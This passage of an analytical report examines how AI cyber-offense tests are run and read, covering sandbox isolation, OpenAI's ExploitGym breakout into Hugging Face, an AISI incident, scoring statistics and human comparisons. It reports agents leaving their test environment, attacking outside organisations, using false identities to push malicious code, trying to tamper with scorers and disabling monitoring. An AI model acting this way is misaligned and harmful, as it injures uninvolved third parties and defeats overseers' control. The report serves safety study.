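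Whether the third premise holds depends on the company. CISA's testers broke into both organisations through faulty configuration, exposed credentials and excessive permissions, without using a zero-day. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that AI models from four developers reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Many real networks thus have weaknesses that are easier to exploit than anything the Astra models faced in Zero Energy. A bank with current updates, all its protections on and no such mistakes would be a harder target.

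The fourth premise has the least support. None of the AISI ranges described here had staff to respond to an attack, and Irregular's evasion scores give some reason to think that a good security team would notice the agent. But many small companies have no such team, and even a good one may be slow to react at night. A range with human or AI defenders would provide direct evidence.

The fifth premise is that criminals have the same access to the model as the testers. OpenAI's safeguards and vetting are meant to prevent this for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested the model with the safeguards disabled, so its results don't measure how well these protections work. A criminal with only the public version may achieve much less than the model did in the test.

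The chance of a breach can be written as a product:

chance of breach = chance of gaining a foothold × chance of taking control from there × chance that nobody stops the attack in time

Zero Energy mostly provides evidence about the second factor. As an invented example, suppose an attacker with the unrestricted model gains a foothold in half of all attempts, always takes control from there unless somebody intervenes, and escapes the staff's notice for long enough in 30% of cases. The chance of a breach is then 0.5 × 1 × 0.3, or 15%. The model's perfect score on the range is therefore compatible with a modest risk to any one company. The risk to companies as a group could still be high. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, an attacker could target 100 similar companies for about $17,000 and expect to breach 15 of them.

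According to Epoch AI, some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good argument against treating a high score as a forecast of disaster, but it is weaker evidence about what a model can do, because safeguards may have prevented misuse or capable attackers may have had little reason to change their methods.

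More recent evidence from real networks is mixed. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers often combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and the NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses. This supports the view that an attacker does not need a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra to breach a poorly protected company, but it provides little evidence about whether Astra could breach a well protected one.

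AISI says its results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a bigger budget or a human adviser could improve on them, and a model that solves a range every time may be able to solve a harder one. This is a sound view of the model's ability, but the success rate on Zero Energy should not be treated as a minimum for real companies, because the missing staff, the disabled protections and the router error all made success more likely.

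The distinction matters for OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can find zero-days of every severity in a wide range of well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish. AISI says its results support the rating, particularly on the second criterion. That is reasonable because the models received only an objective and devised new techniques to reach it, though the router error weakens the claim that they did so from start to finish. Zero Energy is not a real-world critical system, so the results cannot show whether a model meets the first criterion.

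The NCSC responded on the day AISI published the results, without waiting for a more realistic test. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), tells all organisations that progress in AI has changed the risks they face. Constantin reports that the agency wants them to reassess their resilience now. This advice can apply to a company even if some of the premises don't. An organisation that has no security staff and installs updates late already meets the third and fourth premises, and it can address both without knowing how well GPT-6.2 Astra could attack a bank.

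## Isolating the test from outside systems

AISI kept the agents on Zero Energy off the internet. An agent that can take over a simulated company might do the same to a real one it could reach, so testers also have to protect people outside the test. They rely mainly on isolation, the technical barriers that keep an agent away from outside systems and from the grading machinery.

### The layers

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three parts. Tooling limits determine which tools the agent may use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from taking over the machine it runs on, and network isolation controls which other systems it can contact. AISI has helped CAISI and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research adopt its open-source isolation tools.

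Containers and virtual machines isolate the host from the test, and AISI offers virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI also runs the test from a program outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's commands run. This program sends each command the model requests into the sandbox. AISI acknowledges that a future agent might try to attack the program from inside the sandbox.

The simplest network rule is that the agent has no route to the internet, either directly or through another system. Runs should also be separate from each other. Testers often run hundreds of copies of an agent at once. If the copies can all write to the same service, one can pass information to the rest, and the score no longer measures what one agent can do alone.

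Passwords and keys inside the environment should not work on any system outside it. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and electronic intelligence agency, advises in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) that any working credentials a test needs should be short-lived and easy to revoke. It also tells testers to rehearse an emergency shutdown. Monitoring should run outside the agent's environment so the agent can't alter the records.

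Testers combine several layers because any of them can fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that one barrier fails in 1 run in 100. If an agent attempted each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks once, it would get past the barrier about nine times. If a second, independent barrier fails equally often, both fail in 1 run in 10,000, and the chance of at least one escape in the whole benchmark is about 9%:

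1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01)^898 ≈ 0.09

A third such barrier would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. These figures are too low if the barriers depend on the same faulty software, or if agents share what they learn, because one agent's discovery then helps all the others.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

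About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. This copying also harms testing, because a private test loses much of its value once its contents are public.

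Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the model. OpenAI also paused some training of new models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

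OpenAI's later analysis identified four safeguards that it used elsewhere but not in this test:

| Missing safeguard | What it does | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Block dangerous requests and answers | They would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe |
| Production instructions and harness | Steer the agent to stay within bounds | They can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold |
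| Automatic review | Has a second model check risky actions before they run | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs examined |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Alerts staff to misbehaviour | It would have alerted them over a day before the intrusion |

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, because they would have blocked the test itself. But monitoring would not have affected the agents' ability to write exploits. Automatic review could have blocked actions aimed at outside systems while allowing attacks on the assigned target. OpenAI could have kept much of its protection and still measured the models' full ability.

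The estimates in the table probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring, and only then checked whether the monitoring would have caught it. Outsiders have not confirmed the estimates. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour, but Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and planned remedies from the investigation.

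### The remedies

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a new design that should still contain an agent that compromises one part of it. High-risk model code must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of computers. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach. High-risk tests are not allowed direct or indirect internet access, though some can use a service that supplies stored copies of online material.

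OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, and the most severe alerts go to staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A run might therefore continue for about an hour after detection, which is short compared with an intrusion of two and a half days but long enough for an agent to do serious damage. OpenAI is also developing ways to stop all tests of a given kind at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

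In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, and security staff dealt with related activity in early July. The leaders handling the July problem did not know how significant it was, and testing resumed. Better alerts would not have been enough, so OpenAI's revised plan specifies which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The company is also changing how it trains its models, rewarding them for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely.

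Several of these remedies were still under development when OpenAI published the report. Later, in October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This is a strong reason to keep the monitoring system out of the agent's reach.

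### Whether the environment must be more secure than the target

The July incident tests the argument by Abdelnabi and colleagues, discussed earlier, that a test environment must be more secure than its target. In their example, the target is a well-vetted cryptographic library running in a container on an ordinary Linux system, and the agent may find it easier to get past the container than to find a subtle flaw in the library.

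An agent may have a reason to break out if it believes answers are available outside, even if they aren't. OpenAI says its models inferred that Hugging Face might hold ExploitGym solutions. Keeping the answers secret therefore does not remove the motive to look for them.

The argument assumes that an agent will use whichever route it finds easier, and some evidence from the incident supports this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents evidently looked for other routes mostly when the intended one was very hard or did not exist.

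The argument also assumes that training and instructions will not reliably stop an agent from misbehaving. Some agents in OpenAI's test recognised that the activity was unethical and refused to join in, but a single agent that continues can cause an intrusion, so it is not enough for most agents to behave well.

The environment needs to withstand the agent under test, however hard or easy the target is. The argument is sound as a warning, but it sets the wrong standard by requiring the environment to be more secure than the target. Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution, and no environment can be more secure than a target that can't be broken. Testers can also make the agent less likely to attack the environment by checking that tasks are solvable and giving the agent an acceptable way to give up.

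### The tools real attackers have

The obvious objection to strict isolation is that criminals can use the internet. They can download software, search for leaked passwords and write to a company's staff.

AISI found this argument persuasive and used to give agents open internet access in its cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened in July 2026, when AISI ran seven models on two ranges. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

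Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Agents using Mythos 5 went outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. Later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, so this rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would go outside a test elsewhere.

No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access from it. AISI had accepted the risk of that access with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

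Testers can often provide tools without open internet access by putting software packages and documentation inside the environment, or by allowing only approved sites, as CAISI does. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened network controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It had resumed most testing by 1 October.

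Both Astra models solved Zero Energy offline, which suggests that isolation does not necessarily hide a strong ability. An offline failure is harder to interpret, because the agent might have succeeded with something it could have found online. Simulated websites and staff can replace some of what isolation removes, but the test still loses some realism. That is a reasonable trade-off for keeping an agent away from people who never agreed to take part.

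### Two readings of the July incident

Many security engineers saw the OpenAI incident as an ordinary failure in their own field. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI ran models trained to find and exploit flaws in an environment unfit for hostile code. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in browsers, assume that an attacker will eventually get through, so they limit the damage in advance. Horatau also points out that staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June but decided they did not need to stop it. On this reading, the agents' success was due partly to the environment and not only to the models.

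Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the rest of the world. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor also quoted there, objects to calling the agent "rogue" because it did what it was asked to do, by cheating.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, disagrees with the last point. OpenAI had asked for solutions to a set of tasks, and hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to get them. This leads to the second reading, that models will take unauthorised actions to score well.

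The records of the agents' reasoning support this reading. At least one agent noted that its actions were arguably unauthorised and carried on. Greenblatt reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Many agents already had the secret value but had read about ExploitGym's second check and believed the value would not be enough. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

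OpenAI also found that this kind of behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Agents had sometimes received a reward after exploiting the training environment, which encouraged them to do it again.

Neither reading is enough by itself. Horatau is right about the engineering but wrong to conclude that the incident is not about AI. Poor isolation explains how agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they tried. AISI's incident is especially hard to explain as a failed sandbox, because the agents attacked outsiders without breaking any barrier. In some runs, they did so even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

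The models' motives are uncertain for two reasons. AISI cannot tell when its agents understood that their actions were real, and some may have thought they were still in a fictional exercise. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on instructions. But a reduction of that size would still leave some risk in a large test, since it would have left seven of the 700 agents, which might still have been enough to cause harm.

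### California's lawsuit and public guidance

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Alabama's attorney general had already issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged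 violations, and $2,500 from each defendant per proven violation.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The warnings in May and June support this view. In OpenAI's favour, its agents used previously unknown flaws, and Saxe says companies had run such tests for years. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

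Published guidance gives some idea of adequate safeguards, although the most specific advice appeared after the incident. The Australian guidance, dated 12 November, is for tests in which agents can run code or use networks, or testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, and not to rely only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with companies to develop best practice, which could later inform formal standards, but AISI does not want to impose requirements itself.

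In the United States, Hamin and Edelman's advice for CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST, covers agents that cheat through internet access. It mainly addresses misleading scores rather than harm to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists shared approaches to cyber evaluations and safeguards among the aims of its *AI-Cyber Workstream*.

### Tests on live systems

Some tests cannot isolate the agent from real systems because a real system is the target. Abdelnabi and colleagues call this live evaluation and compare it to bug bounty programmes, in which people look for flaws in systems that are in use. A live test shows how an agent performs on current software and real configurations, but it is harder to repeat and can damage systems people depend on. Much of the protection that isolation provides in other tests has to come from the owner's permission, a defined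 scope and a human who can stop the test.

Testing a system without its owner's permission is an attack. Hugging Face had not agreed to let OpenAI's agents probe its systems, and the maintainer in AISI's incident had not agreed to take part. An owner can give permission only for systems it controls. If a company's website runs on another firm's servers, a test that might affect those servers needs that firm's consent too.

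The legal position is less clear when an agent attacks without anyone telling it to. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, notes that a hacking offence requires someone to hack knowingly, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. But a tester who deliberately directs an agent at a live system could hardly claim the attack was unintended.

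A test's scope states which systems the agent may attack, by what methods and for how long. It must identify those systems exactly. The software company Hexnode describes a test by Irregular in which a fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain, and an OpenAI model attacked the live website by mistake. Irregular paused its tests and notified the affected third parties. A list of permitted network addresses would have identified the target more clearly than a name.

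The scope should also cover methods. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Written limits are not enough, though. A network filter that allows only the permitted addresses will work even if the agent does not follow its instructions.

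A human must also be able to stop the test and must learn of problems in time to do so. AISI ended every run within an hour of its security alert on 28 July, but the agents' actions had started on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. No one can read every command as it happens when dozens of runs are in progress, so software has to block clear violations immediately and alert a person to doubtful cases. That person needs the authority to stop the test without first proving that harm has occurred.

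## Effort allowed, repeated runs and comparison with people

Stopping a run may prevent harm, but it may also cut off an agent that was about to succeed. Limits on time, spending and the number of attempts can also cut an agent off too early. A score therefore depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, time and repeated attempts.

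### The conditions of a test

To interpret a score, a defender needs to know the exact model version, the harness, the safeguards, the number of attempts, and the limits on time, money and tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes).

Different versions of a model can have the same name. AISI got better results from Mythos Preview in May than in April, using a newer checkpoint (a later version of the model). Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, so the public version may differ from the tested one in more than its safeguards.

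The largest claimed effect of a harness comes from Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The consulting firm had 18 models attack a simulated company network, each with a computer to attack from but no supporting software. Claude Mythos scored 80 on the firm's index and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13, but with an attack harness, Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos. "Rivaled" is vaguer than a score, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that the firm published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. Still, the claim is consistent with the smaller difference that Shi and colleagues found between Claude Code and OpenHands.

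Results also depend on whether the target's standard protections are on. With them off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 ExploitGym tasks. When Wang and colleagues reran those tasks with the protections on, it succeeded on 45. GPT-5.5's total fell from 120 to 21.

### Best effort and the public product

Testers remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym under OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that switch off the usual filters for approved security research, and GPT-5.5 scored 120. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, it scored zero because the filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used a single tool. The score of 120 measures the model's ability, while the zero shows how the public product responds to a plain request for an exploit.

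Neither result is an absolute limit. The research programmes remove filters but not the model's own trained tendency to refuse, so some failures in the main test were refusals. And a criminal whose plain request fails may try to talk the model past its rules, which is called jailbreaking. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time:

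1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Attempts are not really independent, and an attacker may not get ten tries because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. Still, a single-request refusal rate can make a safeguard seem stronger than it is against a persistent attacker.

Developers' safety staff need results from tests without safeguards to estimate how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, and from tests with safeguards to estimate how likely that failure is. National agencies mostly need the best-effort result, because they have to prepare for attackers who steal a model, get around its safeguards or obtain a similar model without any.

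To judge the current threat, a bank's security team needs to know what attackers can do with the models they can get, including open models in good harnesses. To choose a tool for scanning the bank's own code, the team needs results from the product it can buy, with the safeguards on, because safeguards can block scans. Maintainers who want to scan their own projects also need results from the public product.

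### Time, tokens and money

For its main results, ExploitGym allowed models two hours per task. Wang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview with a six-hour limit. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first 30 minutes and made almost no progress after that. Mythos Preview improved quickly in the first hour and was still improving well past the two-hour mark, with no clear plateau. The two-hour limit therefore had almost no effect on Opus 4.6's score, but it lowered Mythos Preview's.

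AISI found the same pattern when it limited tokens instead of time. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds five points, for example, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 22 points, and gaining five more requires raising it to 100 million.

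A single attempt is cheap even with a large token budget. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing becomes expensive because testers need many tasks and several runs of each, whereas an attacker may care about only one target.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that testers should report a curve of success against budget instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on the agent's ability. A flat curve is some evidence that the agent has reached its limit, at least with that harness. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour cyber range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. *How Inference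 Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing old and new models over the same wide range of budgets, because a comparison at one low budget may hide much of the newer model's advantage.

Irregular suggests another measure, cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

If ten runs cost $20 each and three succeed, each success costs about $67. When the budget per run is very small, the cost per success is high because hardly any runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success gives a security team a rough estimate of what an attacker would have to spend on computing.

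Combining the results of several models also raises the number of tasks solved. On ExploitGym, the best single configuration was Mythos Preview, which solved 157 tasks. The overlaps that Wang and colleagues report imply that the two-hour runs of all seven models together solved 190. Adding the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. An attacker with access to several models could benefit from this variety, but no single agent solved 239 tasks. A combined total can rise but never fall as testers add runs, even if no model improves, so two totals are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of runs.

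### Success within several attempts

An agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs has a 30% success rate, but an attacker who can try five times will probably do better than 30%. If an agent has made n runs and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate of its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

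On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so n = 10 and c = 3 for each model. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, 21 contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Estimated chance of at least one success |
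|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 8 | 100% |

The 100% estimate in the last row should not be taken literally. Only seven of the ten runs failed, so any eight of them must include a success. An agent with a true success rate of 30% would still fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

The estimate also assumes that no run affects another. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one model build on another model's progress on the same target. Testers therefore have to restore the target to its original state before each run.

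On a benchmark with many tasks, testers calculate the chance of success for each task and then average. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of CyberGym's flaws in one trial with a $2 limit, and 66.7% in 30 trials without that limit. Thirty trials cost about $45 per task, or $1.50 per trial, so most of the gain probably came from repetition rather than higher spending per trial. If every task had offered the same 28.9% chance, 30 trials would have solved almost all of them. A third remained unsolved, so the model had little or no chance on many tasks.

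The same model found previously unknown flaws in 5% of the programs with one trial and in over 33% with 30.

Whether to count repeated attempts depends on who can recognise a success and what happens after a failure. An attacker with a copy of a program can try an exploit on it many times in private and will know when it works. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the staff and end the attack. A maintainer who runs 30 searches for unknown flaws has 30 sets of reports to check. The success rate for a single attempt is therefore more relevant to an intrusion that has to stay unnoticed, while the rate over many attempts is more relevant to an exploit that the attacker can develop offline.

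### Twelve successes in twelve runs

GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, the network where AISI had planted no route, in all 12 runs. Its true success rate there may still be below 100%. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p^12. The exact two-sided 95% confidence interval leaves out rates so low that 12 successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time:

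p^12 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.735

The interval therefore runs from about 74% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which gives an interval of about 72% to 100%. The runs provide almost no evidence that the newer model is more reliable on this network, although it was clearly faster and cheaper.

Intervals are much wider for mixed results. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the exact interval is about 7% to 65%. This makes the 92% estimate for five attempts uncertain too. A true success rate of 7% would give about a 30% chance of at least one success in five attempts, while a rate of 65% would give more than 99%. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones is also weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able versions, each with a true rate of about 45%, would differ by at least three successes about one time in four. The newer version's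 completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence.

The interval for Zero Energy accounts for luck within a run, such as the agent happening to try a good idea early. It applies only to repeated runs on that network, so more runs would narrow it but would not show how well the agent performs on other networks.

To estimate the success rate across company networks, AISI would have to treat each network as one observation. Even if it had picked Zero Energy at random from all such networks, it would have one success in one trial, and the exact interval would run from 2.5% to 100%. One success on each of 12 randomly chosen networks would raise the lower limit to 74%.

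### Expert time and competition results

Testers often compare agents with people to judge how hard a task is, which confidence intervals don't show. They commonly estimate how long an expert would need for each task. AISI uses these estimates to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

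AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and AISI had few human timings for those. The people it timed may also have been unusually fast or slow. Even accurate human timings would be an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI, because some tasks that people do quickly are hard for models, and vice versa.

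The horizon also depends on the token budget. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the strongest models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task AISI describes in the set takes 12 hours, so the higher figure appears to be an extrapolation. The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons under the low limit had been doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper under the high limit. Time horizons are therefore more useful for following a trend under fixed conditions than for estimating how many hours of an attacker's work a model can replace.

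Competitions provide human results for comparison, often from skilled and motivated people. But the contestants choose to enter, and an AI entrant may be more than one agent. Anthropic reports that Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes of a 2025 contest, partly because several copies worked on different challenges at once. This is a fair measure of what a company or attacker that can afford several copies could do, but it doesn't compare one agent with one person.

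Some AI entrants also have human help. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. About 73% of the 120 AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. People oversaw the AI teams, so the contest measured people and AI working together. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the human-only group may have included more casual entrants. The AI teams' advantage was largest among the lower-ranked teams and shrank towards the top, so it would be misleading to apply the overall difference to the best professionals.

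### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

A direct trial avoids some of these problems by giving agents and people the same target under similar conditions. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. A penetration test is an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses before criminals do. Ten professionals were each paid $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers also tested their own agent harness, ARTEMIS, and counted only its first ten hours.

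In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other agents, and a separate part checks each finding before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other combined several models from different companies. The percentages of valid reports that Lin and colleagues published correspond to these counts:

| Participant | Reports | Valid | False | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 0 | 111.4 |
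| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 2 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 19.4 |
| All ten professionals | 71 | 69 | 2 | 25.4 to 111.4 |

The 69 valid human reports covered 49 different vulnerabilities, since some people found the same ones. The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but its rank depends on the scoring. Lin and colleagues gave each vulnerability points for its severity and for how difficult it was to find and exploit, and they did not deduct points for false reports. ARTEMIS would have come third by the number of valid findings alone, behind two people with 13 each.

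False reports matter to maintainers and security teams. The ten professionals together submitted two, the same number as the better version of ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS once reported that a default password worked because the server had returned a success code, but the server had only sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this immediately.

ARTEMIS also had difficulty with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control page for Windows machines, but ARTEMIS missed it. ARTEMIS did break into an older server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

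The study provides strong evidence that the harness affects results on large, messy targets. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS but 19.4 in CyAgent, which stopped after less than two hours. On Cybench, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of tasks and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Claude Code refused the university test outright, although ARTEMIS ran on some of the same models without a refusal.

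Lin and colleagues also took four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed and tested whether it had failed to notice them or lacked the skill to exploit them. They gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each. It found all four flaws at least once, which suggests that noticing a flaw was the main difficulty. But it had only one attempt at each level, and it found one flaw with a small hint and missed it with a larger one, so some of these results were probably luck.

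Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS, at $18 an hour, with a professional at $60 an hour. The $18 version used GPT-5 and outscored five of the ten people. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional. Neither figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agent at all times.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A typical penetration test lasts one to two weeks, and ten hours may favour an agent that works on several machines in parallel. Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for reliable statistical tests. The models date from 2025, so the study is a better guide to how to make such comparisons than to what agents can do in late 2026.

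### An agent alone and an agent that helps a person

ARTEMIS worked without human guidance. A different kind of trial measures uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have AI:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

If 20% of novices complete a task alone and 35% complete it with AI, the uplift is 15 percentage points. An agent's own success rate does not determine the uplift. A weak agent can help an expert by doing routine work, while a strong agent adds little if its user ignores its advice or could already do the task.

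The research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial for AISI to measure how much AI tools help people with cybersecurity challenges. According to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted the challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. Sperisen and colleagues report that the improvement from AI tools was not statistically significant, and that people almost never solved the harder challenges even with a chatbot and eight hours.

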